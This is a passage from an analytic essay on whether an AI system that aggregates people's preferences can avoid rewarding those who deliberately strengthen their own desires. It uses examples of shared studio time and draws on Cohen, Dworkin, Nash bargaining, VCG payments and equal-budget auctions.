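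A strategic motive isn't always a reason to blame someone, though. If Tomas hears of her plan and makes himself just as hard to please to keep his half of the week, he is also cultivating a desire to influence the system. Most people would excuse him, because he is only protecting what he had. But judging the two differently requires some idea of what each was entitled to, which supports Dworkin's claim that we need a theory of fair shares.

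### When a strategic desire becomes a conviction

Cohen revised his view in two ways in 2004. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains the first with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry gets the reverse. Steaks cost £10 and hamburgers £2, so Steve can reach 10 units and Harry 50. But Steve cultivated his taste when both foods cost £2, and he couldn't have foreseen that steak would become so expensive. He is responsible for liking steak but not for the cost of liking it, and Cohen clarified that only responsibility for the cost should count against him.

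This doesn't help Ines, who chose her new desire because it would be costly to satisfy.

The second revision might help her. Cohen now separated tastes that rest on a judgement of value from those that don't, such as his own liking for Diet Coke. Someone convinced that difficult modern music is great art can't reasonably be expected to avoid developing a taste for it, or to give it up because concerts are expensive, since that would mean acting against something deep in themselves. So Cohen now supported compensating people for such tastes even if they had chosen to develop them.

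By the end of her year, Ines may sincerely believe that painting is the most valuable thing she could do with her life, and she may no longer think about Tomas or the system. An accurate reader would find her conviction as real as anyone else's, so she seems to qualify for Cohen's exemption.

Ines doesn't qualify for the exemption under Knight's interpretation of Cohen. The exemption excuses people who couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid developing a taste, so they must have held the conviction before they developed it. Knight considers someone who develops an expensive taste without valuing it and only later comes to value it. That person had no conviction that required developing the taste, and so should bear its cost. On this reading, what Ines believed the year before matters more than whether her belief in January was sincere.

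Cohen also made an exception for people who welcome the expense of their tastes. He had similarly said in 1989 that a believer might have a claim to public help with a costly religious monument, but not if the religion required the monument to be costly. Ines also wanted her desire to be costly when she made her plan.

Knight is not satisfied with these limits. A snob who learns to love claret because it is expensive is also acting on a judgement of value, and Cohen doesn't explain why that judgement counts for less. Dworkin was puzzled by this as well.

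Knight also doubts that Cohen can limit his exemption. Anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste must think it worth doing, or the attempt would make no sense. Even a man who chooses his drinks by rolling dice, and gets hooked on Diet Coke, is acting on a judgement that he should make his choices by dice. If it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgements, it shouldn't matter whether a judgement is about the drink or about the dice. The exemption would then cover almost everybody, and Cohen's view would be very close to equal welfare. It would cover Ines too, since she judged that the studio was worth a year of her life.

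Dworkin thought from the start that acting on a judgement of value doesn't strengthen a person's claim. In a passage that Knight quotes, Dworkin finds Louis less sympathetic than someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked, because Louis acts so deliberately in his own interests.

Knight suggests that a conviction might make people less responsible for their tastes, and that how much less depends on how hard it would have been to act against the conviction. We would also need to know how the conviction arose and whether the person knew what acting on it would cost. Ines has a weak excuse by this standard. When she made her plan, she wanted the studio only moderately, and she could have left that desire alone without acting against any of her convictions.

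The woman who loves the wood has a much better excuse, because she was already convinced that it must survive. If she could save it by making herself care more, failing to try might feel like a betrayal. So committed campaigners, who have the clearest motive to cultivate a desire, may also have the strongest excuse for doing it.

Dworkin would not let her love of the wood increase her own share of resources. He called preferences like hers impersonal, since they aren't about a person's own life, and gave the example of people who want to conserve beauty they will never see. He thought such preferences shouldn't count when a society tries to make people equal in success or enjoyment. But he was writing about how to divide money and other resources. He treated decisions about whether to protect a landscape as a separate matter of how much political power each person should have.

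### The frustration is real

These arguments against Ines are mostly about what she did in the past. A welfarist, who thinks that only people's welfare matters, can answer that she is unhappy now. Nicholas points out that a taste is expensive only in the resources needed to satisfy it, which shouldn't trouble a welfarist. To a welfarist, the person with the taste just has less welfare. If the week stays split in half, Ines is at 0.35 and Tomas at 0.71, whether or not she is to blame for her unhappiness.

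Cohen accepted that people might still want to help someone in this position. But he thought it much easier to say that charity requires this help than that justice does.

There might be a way to help Ines without taking hours from Tomas. Cohen imagined offering people a free, harmless therapy to rid them of an expensive taste. Scanlon thought a person might have a claim to others' help in getting rid of an interest that had become a crippling obsession. If a therapy could make Ines as easy to please as she used to be, she would be back at 0.71 with half the week.

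If Ines refused the therapy because she wanted to keep the extra hours, her frustration would look less like a misfortune and more like something she accepted in order to keep them. In 1989 Cohen had excluded some burdens that people wouldn't choose to be without, such as the guilt of a believer who thinks it right to feel guilty. But Ines might refuse because she had come to believe in painting, just as a music lover might refuse to be trained to prefer something cheaper. Cohen thought that society might still have to provide for the music lover. No such therapy exists, and an AI system that used one would be changing what people want to make them easier to satisfy, which is what Russell feared machines might do.

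Without a cure, the aggregator faces what the economist James Buchanan in 1975 called the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan hopes a poor man will work, but would rather help him than not, even if he doesn't. Once the man knows this, he has little reason to work. The Samaritan could threaten to withhold help, but wouldn't want to carry out the threat.

The table applies this to Ines and an aggregator that helps the worst off first. It leaves out what the year costs her.

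| What Ines does | What the aggregator does | Welfare of the worst-off person | Worth of Ines's hours by her original desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as she is | Splits the week in half | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Becomes harder to please | Still splits it in half | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Becomes harder to please | Gives her four fifths | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The designers would like Ines to stay as she is. They could announce that the system will ignore any desire someone cultivates to get more hours. If she believes them, she has no reason to spend the year cultivating one. But if she does so anyway, the aggregator has to choose in January between leaving her at 0.35 and bringing both of them to 0.45, and a rule that helps the worst off first picks 0.45. Ines can work this out beforehand, so she has no reason to believe the announcement.

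Accurate reading makes the threat even less believable. A human official could suspect that Ines was exaggerating and refuse her with a clear conscience, but the aggregator would measure exactly how unhappy she was.

One possible solution is to have the aggregator follow a fixed rule, if its designers are willing to give up the power to change it later. The threat would then do no harm as long as everyone believed it and acted on it. But some people would misunderstand the rule, and the desires of others would change for unrelated reasons. Unless the system could tell these people apart from those who cultivated desires to gain weight in the aggregation, it would frustrate them all.

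### What carries over to the sum rule

Almost all of this debate is about bringing people to the same level. Louis asks for more money because he has fallen behind others. Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who is behind. If Ines has learned to love painting, she has no disadvantage and isn't asking for compensation, so Cohen's question about whether people are responsible for their disadvantage doesn't arise.

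Scanlon's argument applies best here. He denied that the strength of a preference measures the strength of a claim, but the sum rule uses it that way.

Rawls also argued, originally against utilitarianism, that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others shouldn't count in deciding what is just. An unrestricted sum rule counts this pleasure, so someone could gain influence by cultivating contempt. Cohen agreed and suggested that believers in equal welfare count only inoffensive welfare. A sum rule could adopt the same restriction, which resembles Russell's idea of giving less weight to envy.

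Whether Dworkin's argument applies here depends on whether Tomas had a right to half the week before the aggregator measured anything. Someone who accepts the sum rule as fundamental will say he didn't, because in their view the hours belong to nobody until the aggregator has worked out where they do the most good.

The welfarist reply is stronger under the sum rule when Ines learns to enjoy painting more. If she gets twice as much from studio time, total welfare rises from 1.41 to 2.24, so the aggregator faces no dilemma. But most of that gain doesn't depend on taking hours from Tomas. If the week stayed split in half, the total would still be 2.12, and Tomas would be as well off as before. Designers who wanted to protect him could keep the even split, which would lower the total by about 5%.

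The dilemma comes back if she learns to be miserable without the studio. Total welfare then falls from 1.41 to 1.12 if the week stays split in half, and to 1.24 if she gets four fifths of it. So the aggregator gives her four fifths, even though total welfare would have been higher if she had never changed.

Tomas loses the same hours in both cases. He didn't cause the loss and had no say in it, so by Cohen's standard he is the one who can complain of bad luck.

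## Can an aggregator be designed so that stronger desires gain nothing?

Tomas would have no complaint if Ines's year of painting had not changed his studio hours. A designer could guarantee that by ignoring their desires and giving each of them half the week forever. A rule that responds to people's desires without rewarding them for strengthening those desires is harder to find. Economists have proposed several rules that come close, mostly for other reasons.

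### Putting everyone on the same scale

One approach is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then add them up. The mathematician John Isbell suggested this scale in 1959. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that rescaling and adding is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions Kenneth Arrow had proved impossible to satisfy together.

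If Ines comes to want everything twice as much, the rescaling cancels the change. When she and Tomas share the studio by the hour, the rescaling also cancels the other changes that gained her up to 83% of the week under the sum and levelling rules. Each of those changes makes her utility a multiple of √x plus or minus a constant. Rescaling turns it back into √x, so she gets half the week.

But rescaling sets only the two ends of a person's scale. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy are deciding what to do with the building's courtyard. Option A is a vegetable garden, B is a basketball court, and C is a compromise with a few vegetable beds and one hoop.

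| | A (garden) | C (compromise) | B (court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Cy | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The compromise wins. Now suppose Ana spends a few months dwelling on how cramped the beds would be, until she values the compromise at only 0.2. Its total falls to 1.5, and the garden wins with 1.6. Judged by her original desires, Ana gets an outcome worth 1 instead of 0.6. She gained this by coming to value the compromise less, while her desire for the garden stayed the same.

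The designers also have to decide which options set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list five things we might want from a rule: that it make consistent choices between gambles, follow preferences everyone shares, treat people alike, ignore preferences about unavailable options, and compare two options in the same way whatever else is available. No rule can do all five. Designers can rescale over the options on the current menu if they let the comparison between two options depend on what else is available. They can instead rescale over every option that might ever come up, but then preferences about unavailable options can affect the result.

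Rescaling over the menu protects Tomas completely when only one person can have the studio. There are two options, so each person's favourite counts as 1 and the other as 0, and Ines ties with Tomas whether she wants the room with strength 6 or 900. With more people, adding up the ones and zeros is a majority vote. But with three options, majority votes between pairs can form a cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

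Rescaling over all possible options avoids these circles, but it measures Ines's desire for the studio against everything else she could want. Her year of painting then increases the weight of that desire again, and losing interest in the rest of her life would increase it too.

Someone who chooses the options can also exploit the rule without changing any desires. Suppose a neighbour proposes option D, which is to tar over the courtyard. Ana dislikes D as much as the basketball court, while Ben and Cy would put it at −1 on their old scales. All three prefer the compromise to D, so D can't win. But D is now the bottom of Ben's and Cy's scales, which compresses their scores for the other options into the top half. The garden now beats the compromise by 2.3 to 2.25. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow recognized in 1951 that options with no chance of winning can affect this method's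 result.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Using the best and worst options to set the scale also favours people who see things in black and white. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes this point with an example about moral theories, which need a common scale for much the same reason people's desires do. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that divides all acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. If both scales have the same length, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

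The paper tentatively favours giving each person's utilities the same variance, which measures how far they typically lie from that person's average. We can imagine that everyone starts out indifferent between all options and gets the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference. If distance is measured in the usual way, everyone's utilities then have the same variance.

Suppose there are ten options. One resident's liking for them rises in even steps, while another finds five perfect and five worthless. The average gap between two options is 36% larger for the second resident when both scales run from 0 to 1, but 13% smaller when the scales have equal variances.

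The new method makes little difference to Ana. With equal variances, she has to lower her opinion of the compromise to just under 0.29, instead of just under 0.3. The method also gives people a reason to stop caring about most things. If the resident with evenly spaced preferences became indifferent between the eight options in the middle, the gap between her best and worst options would count for 43% more, because differences among those eight would no longer take up part of her fixed variance.

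Other scales reward different changes in desire. Armstrong's proposal for combining one person's preferences sets the best outcome at 1 and the average one at 0, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls max-mean normalisation. If designers used it to combine different people's preferences, it would favour anyone who is content with nearly every outcome but dreads one. Such a person's average is close to their best, so the method stretches their scale and gives more weight to the outcome they dread. Someone who wanted to block the basketball court could therefore gain influence by learning to love every other option.

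### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that needs no common scale. For each outcome, it measures how much each person gains over what they would have if nobody agreed, then multiplies those gains. It chooses the outcome with the largest product. If Ines's gains double, every product doubles, so the choice stays the same. Becoming miserable without the studio doesn't help her either, because it also lowers the value of what she would have if nobody agreed.

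What matters is how quickly her returns diminish. Suppose each person's utility from a share x of the week is x to the power b, and the fallback is no hours and a utility of 0. The aggregator maximises

x^b₁ × (1 − x)^b₂,

where b₁ belongs to Ines and b₂ to Tomas. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives b₁/x = b₂/(1 − x), so

x = b₁/(b₁ + b₂).

Their shares of the week are proportional to their values of b. Both start at b = ½, meaning each values a share at its square root, so they split the week equally. If Ines raises her b to 1, she gets two thirds of the week, which is worth 0.82 by her original desires, up from 0.71.

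At b = ½, half the week gives Ines 71% of the satisfaction of a whole week, but at b = 1 it gives her only 50%. She might raise her b from ½ to 1 by taking up huge canvases that need long unbroken sessions, so scattered hours are of little use to her. Adding up rescaled utilities rewards the same change even more, giving her three quarters of the week.

This may be harder than working up a craving. The cravings in Konova's experiment barely changed how quickly returns diminished, so a similar craving for studio hours would gain Ines almost nothing under Nash's rule. But nobody has tested whether a year of practice would change that rate.

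The curve also describes how people feel about risk. At b = ½, Ines would accept a quarter of the week for certain in place of a coin flip between the whole week and nothing. At b = 1, she would need half. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reports, in a review of earlier work, that under Nash's rule a person does better when the other bargainer is more averse to risk. So if people can lie about their attitude to risk but not about which outcomes they prefer, they should always claim to be as unafraid of risk as the rules allow. When everyone does so and there is only one good to divide, they get equal shares. Ines and Tomas would also return to half the week each if both moved to b = 1, although each would get less out of that half than before.

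Risk aversion usually weakens a person's bargaining position, but Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that a more risk-averse person can get better terms when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* also argues that the usual pattern is fragile, and can disappear when one person is more risk-averse than the other almost everywhere but not everywhere. Someone planning to change their attitude to risk to get better terms would therefore need to know a good deal about the choices ahead.

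People can also gain by coming to like the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement the studio stays locked, and Ines and Tomas each have to use the damp basement room, which is worth nothing to either of them. If Ines comes to value the basement at 0.3, Nash's rule gives her about 62% of the studio hours. Becoming content with less is healthier than most of the changes that other rules reward, but Tomas still loses hours when Ines does it.

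### Making people pay for what they take from others

A designer could also let Ines strengthen her desire and charge her for its effect on Tomas. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which takes its name from three economists who developed it separately, chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each person for the harm they cause the others. *VCG Payments for Portfolio Allocations in Online Advertising* (2015) gives the general formula. Person i pays

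hᵢ − (the total value of the chosen outcome to everyone else),

where hᵢ can depend on the others' preferences but not on i's own. Usually hᵢ is what the others would have got if i had not taken part.

In the version where one person gets the whole studio, Ines, whose desire now has strength 9, would win it over Tomas, whose desire has strength 7. She would have to pay 7, because that is what he loses. Suppose money is worth the same to both of them and is measured in the same units as their desires. By her original desires, she would then be paying 7 for something worth only 6.

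The same holds for any change she could make. Let u be her original utility and a the outcome the aggregator chooses. Judged by u, her result after paying is

u(a) + (the value of a to everyone else) − hᵢ.

She can't affect hᵢ. The rest is the total value to everyone, counting her original desires, and the aggregator would have maximised that total if she had kept those desires. Changing them therefore can't increase it.

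Her later self may judge this differently, since she now loves painting. Economists have studied this case as investment. For instance, a firm bidding for a radio licence can first build equipment that makes the licence worth more to it. *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992) started this line of work. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result that, under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a bidder profits from an investment if and only if it raises total welfare after subtracting its cost.

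The table applies this to Ines, before subtracting the cost of her year. The payment doesn't change the total, because the building receives what Ines pays.

| What Ines does | Who gets the studio | Ines's result by her final desires | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 with it and 0 without it | Tomas | 0 | 7 |
| Learns to enjoy it more (9 and 0) | Ines, who pays 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Learns to suffer without it (6 and −3) | Ines, who pays 7 | −1 | 6 |

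The sum rule gave her the studio at no charge in both of the last two cases. With payments, she loses by cultivating suffering, and she gains by cultivating enjoyment only if the year costs her less than 2. *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) proves that among rules that maximise total value, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that give people the right incentive to invest. It also shows that a rule that is nearly strategyproof comes correspondingly close to giving that incentive.

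Tomas still loses a studio worth 7 to him, and the building can't give him Ines's payment because he would then profit from wanting the studio more. If the studio were worth 8.9 to him, he would still lose it, but Ines would have to pay him 8.9.

### Where payments fail

Payments work badly against groups. If the wood's 1,000 defenders all raise their strength from 6 to 10, they beat the car park's 9,000 supporters by 10,000 to 9,000. They would still win by 9,990 to 9,000 if any one defender were removed, so no single defender changes the outcome and none has to pay. Each gains 6, measured by their original desires. In *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, Safronov discusses the same weakness when groups lie, and notes that bidders in real auctions have jointly understated their bids. He modifies the mechanism so that, under certain conditions, groups can't gain from misreporting.

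Payments can also reward whoever changes first. Suppose neither Ines nor Tomas cares about the studio yet, but each could learn to love it at a strength of 9. The effort of learning would subtract 5 from Ines's gain but only 2 from Tomas's. If Ines learns first, Tomas would have to pay 9 to take the studio from her, so he has no reason to learn. She gets the studio free and gains 4, whereas he would have gained 7 if he had learned instead. Tomoeda (2015), in *Implementation of Efficient Investments in Mechanism Design*, proved that every rule that maximises total value has bad outcomes of this kind in some situations if people can invest only before the rule is applied.

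Tomoeda's remedy is to let people invest after the decision too. Tomas could then bid 7 without having changed, because he knows he could learn to love the studio for 2 once he had it. Ines would have to pay 7 for it on top of the 5 she had already spent, so she wouldn't have started. For a taste like painting, this would mean giving the studio to the person who could most easily grow to love it. Even an accurate reading of present desires wouldn't reveal who that is.

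An AI serving millions of people would also have to take shortcuts, because finding the exact best outcome can take far too much computation. Akbarpour and colleagues show how a shortcut that looks harmless can ruin the incentives. In their example, a container has room for items with a total size of 1. Bidder A's item has size 0.4 and is worth almost nothing, B's has size 0.6 and is worth 1, and C's has size 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The best choice is to pack A and B. The shortcut finds the best packing unless one item makes up at least 99% of the total value, in which case it packs only that item. It therefore never loses more than 1% of the possible value.

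But A can spend 200 to make its item worth very slightly more than 200. A pays nothing for its place in the container, so even a tiny profit makes this worthwhile. The algorithm then packs A alone. B loses 1, and A gains almost nothing after its costs. An aggregator with a similar shortcut could neglect everybody else once one person wanted something intensely enough. Akbarpour and colleagues show that an approximate method keeps its guarantee if an increase in how much one person values what they already get never makes the others worse off. They designed a fast method with this property for the container problem.

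The greatest difficulty is that these mechanisms depend on money. Conitzer and Sandholm call the usual assumptions quite unrealistic, since they require that people are indifferent to risk, value money independently of everything else and don't care what happens to their friends or enemies. They add that charging people would be politically impossible in many votes. If Tomas has little left after rent, a rule that measures desires in dollars will count his desires as weak. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) also notes that these mechanisms may not collect enough to cover what they pay out, and that people may prefer not to take part.

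### An equal budget for everyone

Unequal wealth matters less if everyone starts with the same amount to spend. Dworkin imagined people starting a new society on a desert island, each with the same number of clamshells. They use the shells to bid for everything on the island until nobody would swap their purchases for anyone else's. People who want what others want have to pay a high price for it, as teaching notes from Pomona College explain. A tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming could therefore be equal shares.

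In such an auction, Ines can get more of what she now wants more strongly only by giving up some of something else. Suppose she and Tomas each have 100 clamshells to spend on hours in the studio and hours in the garden. At first they both spend 50 on each, so they split the hours evenly. After her year of painting, Ines spends 80 on the studio and 20 on the garden. She gets 62% of the studio hours, because she spends 80 of the 130 clamshells that go to them, but her share of the garden hours falls to 29%.

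We can measure how well each person's original desires are satisfied by multiplying their two shares and taking the square root. Someone with that utility would spend equally on the studio and the garden. By this measure, Ines's change lowers her own satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.42. It raises Tomas's from 0.50 to 0.52 because, although he has fewer studio hours than before, he gets most of the garden at a low price.

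With so few bidders, a small gain is still possible. Suppose Tomas spent 80 clamshells on the studio from the start. If Ines came to want the studio more and spent 62 on it instead of 50, she would do about 2% better by her original desires, because her bids affect both prices. In a building with hundreds of residents, one person's bids would hardly change the prices, and this advantage would nearly disappear.

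Gaming the earlier methods can lead to the same outcome as equal budgets. Sobel found that people who game a rule that rescales and adds utilities end up with equal-income market divisions, and Kıbrıs reports a similar result for a large class of two-person bargaining rules. If cultivation works like misreporting, people might spend years changing themselves and end up with roughly what Dworkin's auction would have given them at the start.

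The auction works only if people have several things to trade off. If the studio were the only thing on offer, Ines and Tomas would each spend all their clamshells on it, however much they wanted it. The auction also suits private goods better than a decision about a wood that the whole town shares. An aggregator could extend the idea to shared decisions by giving people a fixed stock of influence to spread over many of them, as in Bostrom's imaginary parliament. A campaigner could then win the vote on the wood by giving up her say on everything else, though that would be easy if she cared only about the wood.

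Equal budgets also disadvantage people whose needs cost more, because someone who has to buy a wheelchair has fewer clamshells left for everything else. Dworkin's answer was hypothetical insurance. We work out how much disability cover the average person would have bought without knowing who would be disabled, collect the premiums as taxes, and pay the benefit to those who have the disability. The Pomona notes raise the objection that the average policy might not pay enough for a disabled person's housing, food and clothing.

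### Counting rankings and capping strength

Ranked voting ignores the strength of desires, but people can still gain by changing their order of preference, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. However, they have to change their desires more. If Ana, Ben and Cy use the Borda count, the compromise wins with 4 points to the garden's 3. Even if Ana came to value the compromise at only 0.01, it would still win, because she would still prefer it to the basketball court.

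She would have to come to prefer the court, her worst option, to the compromise. Even then, all three options would tie on 3 points, and she would need luck in the tie-break. Few people could make themselves prefer something they dislike that much, so rankings protect better in practice than one would expect from the theorem.

A designer who wants to use some information about strength could cap it, so that nobody's preference between two options counts for more than a fixed amount. The cap has to be quite low to protect Tomas. If it is 8, Ines at 9 counts as 8 and still beats his 7. If it is 5, both of them count as 5 from the start and a coin toss decides. A cap works much better against extremes. With a cap of 8, the 1,000 defenders of the wood could count for at most 8,000, however passionate they became, so they could not beat the 9,000 people who want the car park.

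But the same cap would apply to 1,000 people who would lose their homes to the car park, so they could not outvote 9,000 people who would find it slightly convenient.

### What happens to urgent need?

If a rule gives Ines nothing for wanting the studio more, it risks giving too little to someone who wants something badly for a good reason. In a mild example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person values an item at $100 and another values it at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but a bargaining rule that ignores scale has to treat them as if both valued it at $50.

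Peitler and Schlag discuss a much starker case, taken from Pearce. A planner must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Under x, four get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies slowly of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, so a majority vote chooses it. Adding up utilities after rescaling them over these two options also chooses x, because one extra toy then counts as much as a life. Payments would help the sick child only as far as the child could pay.

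This weakens some reassuring results about ranked voting. Researchers have proved limits on how much welfare a voting rule can lose by ignoring the strength of desires, but *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that many of these limits depend on first rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard. Those limits therefore don't protect a child who has far more to lose than the others.

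Rescaling over all possible options solves the case, because each of the other four children could also have fallen ill, and losing one toy out of 1,001 matters very little compared with dying. If losing a toy moves each of them by a thousandth of their scale, the toys add up to 0.004 in favour of x, while the cure counts for nearly 1 in favour of y.

A scale that runs from a terrible death to the best possible life would also protect the sick child from Ines. The studio might be worth 0.006 to her on that scale before her year of painting and 0.009 afterwards. But it wouldn't protect Tomas, who is at 0.007. The scale would also give Ines a slight reason to care less about staying alive, because that would shorten her scale and make the studio count for more.

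Giving each child an equal stock of influence to use across decisions would also help. The sick child could use all of theirs on this one decision, while the others would use hardly any on a toy. But this would fail a child who was ill, hungry and homeless, because that child would have three urgent needs and only one child's influence.

Stronger desires are hard to discount because an intense desire is often the best sign of an urgent need. An aggregator that gives medicine to whoever wants it most will also give it to anyone who manages to want it as much for another reason. To tell these people apart, it needs information other than how strongly they want the medicine.

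The aggregator could assess need directly, in line with Scanlon's view that urgency should rest on a standard people share. The designers could list urgent needs, such as medical care, food and shelter, and have the AI meet those first, using blood tests and bank balances to find out who has them. For everything else, it could use a rule that ignores how strong people's desires are. The sick child would get the cure, and Ines and Tomas would each have the studio for half the week.

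Ines and Tomas would lose fairly little, about 5% of their total welfare if Ines had doubled what she gets from the studio. People with strong desires that aren't on any list would lose more, such as the woman who loves the wood or a believer who wants to build a temple, neither of whom is ill, hungry or homeless. Somebody would also have to write the list, and people would fight over what went on it.

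Such a list works best for needs like insulin, which nobody comes to require by dwelling on it, and worst for distress. No blood test shows how unbearable a person finds a loss, so the AI would have to go back to reading minds, and it would find real misery in someone who had spent a year learning to be miserable. If the list left out distress, people with severe depression would go without help, but including it would reward Ines for making herself miserable, unless the AI also considered how her distress arose.

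## Can the aggregator discount desires by how they were formed?

The aggregator would have to look at how Ines and her neighbour each became unhappy to distinguish her cultivated misery from the neighbour's depression.

### Reading everyone before they know

The simplest way to discount deliberately strengthened desires is to measure everyone's desires before they hear of the scheme and keep using those measurements. Ines would still count as 6 however much she strengthened her desire afterwards, and Tomas would keep the studio. A cut-off date would also exclude Dr Evil's trillion copies, as long as it came before he made them.

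The drawback is that the system ignores every later change, including sincere ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at the start. If he began by endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In the building, Tomas might lose all interest in woodwork and still get the studio every January.

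People's answers can shift within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, the 404 participants changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. For the least consistent people, an AI model trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. Some of this was probably noise, but a record of someone's answers from ten years ago would miss much more change.

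Newcomers are a further problem, because a baby born after the cut-off date has no earlier reading, and neither does a tenant who moves in from abroad. If the system reads the tenant on arrival, the tenant can strengthen their desires beforehand, and if it assigns the tenant an average, it ignores what they want. Arbital argues that coherent extrapolated volition should include very young children partly because they will live in the future it shapes, which is equally true of a child born the day after the cut-off.

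Any cut-off date also favours whoever shaped people's desires before it. Wei Dai made this point about groups that had grown quickly, and it applies equally to advertisers, churches and schools. If a car company had spent the previous decade teaching people to want cars, the cut-off would make its success permanent.

It may already be too late to measure people's desires before anyone had a reason to strengthen them. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI might give stronger preferences more weight, so anyone who read the proposal could have started cultivating stronger desires then. Hardly anyone will have done so, but a strict cut-off would require measurements from before 2004, which nobody took.

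### Counting what people would have wanted anyway

Carroll and colleagues discuss a more flexible approach, which evaluates outcomes by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. It weights each possible set of preferences by how likely the person would have been to hold it.

For the studio, the system could ask what Ines would want this January if the room had always changed hands by rota. Suppose there is a probability *p* that she would have taken up painting anyway and reached 9, and that otherwise she would have stayed at 6. Her desire then counts as

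9p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 3p,

which is more than Tomas's 7 only if *p* is above one third.

This method allows for sincere change, since Tomas's score would drop if he would have tired of woodwork under a rota too. Ines can't raise her score by changing herself, because nothing she does this year affects what she would have done without the rule. But she can try to mislead the system about what she would have done, for instance by filling a diary with plans to take up painting before she officially hears of the scheme. The system can read her present desires accurately, but it can only estimate what she would have wanted without the rule. Deception could therefore help her again, even though accurate reading was supposed to make it useless.

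Carroll and colleagues point out another drawback, that the method ignores any improvement the AI brings about. If the coming reading made Tomas think seriously for the first time about how to spend his evenings, his conclusions wouldn't count.

A related proposal would restrict the system instead of discounting the desire. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should govern how AI systems influence what people come to want. One of its proposed limits caps how far a person's preferences under the AI's policy can differ from those they would develop under a baseline policy, and how fast they can change. The aggregator never tried to persuade Ines of anything, but its rule gave her a reason to strengthen her desire from 6 to 9. If designers counted that as influence, they might have to replace the sum rule with one that gives people less reason to change their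 desires.

### Looking for the motive

The aggregator could also discount only desires that people cultivated to gain weight in the aggregation. It would then have to distinguish Ines from the many people whose desires change for other reasons.

| Person | Tried to change a desire? | Did it to gain weight? | Would have changed under a rota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neighbour who takes up painting to feel less lonely | Yes | No | Yes |
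| A believer who prays for stronger faith | Yes | No | Yes |
| A student who practises Bach until she loves it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A man who falls in love with a painter and wants a studio for her | No | No | Yes |

Deliberate effort doesn't set Ines apart, because self-improvement, religious practice and education all involve it. Better evidence would be that she was thinking about the system when she chose painting over choir, or that she practised more as January approached. Another test would be to announce in July that the studio will be allocated by rota, and see whether she stops painting. But this would require either lying to the residents or really switching to a rota.

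Choices alone reveal little about motives. Some of Keswani's participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices whether these participants were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well. A brain reader might detect the reasons directly, but it would need to read memories and intentions, which is a different task from measuring how strongly someone wants a room.

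Asylum officials already have to decide whether a conviction should count for less because of how it was formed. An Iranian man whose first application in Austria had failed applied again, saying that he had since become a Christian and would face persecution at home. According to *Subsequent applications*, by the EU's asylum agency, the Austrian authorities found the new application credible but gave him a lesser form of protection than refugee status because his own decision had created the risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that authorities may not automatically reject such an application as abuse (*An asylum application based on a religious conversion*, 2024).

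Judging each case individually leads to mistakes, and when few people are strategic, a large share of the people flagged can be wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 people in a city have become miserable without something they want, and 100 of them made themselves miserable on purpose. A detector that catches 90% of the strategic cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 90 people from each group.

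Many people will have mixed motives. Suppose Ines would not have started painting without the system, and would not have kept going if she hadn't enjoyed it. Her desire would not have risen from 6 to 9 if either motive had been missing, so each motive explains the whole increase, even though it seems natural to discount half of it, which would leave her at 7.5, still ahead of Tomas. If instead either motive would have been enough alone, removing the strategic one would change nothing. The facts about what caused the increase therefore don't provide a general formula for dividing it between the motives.

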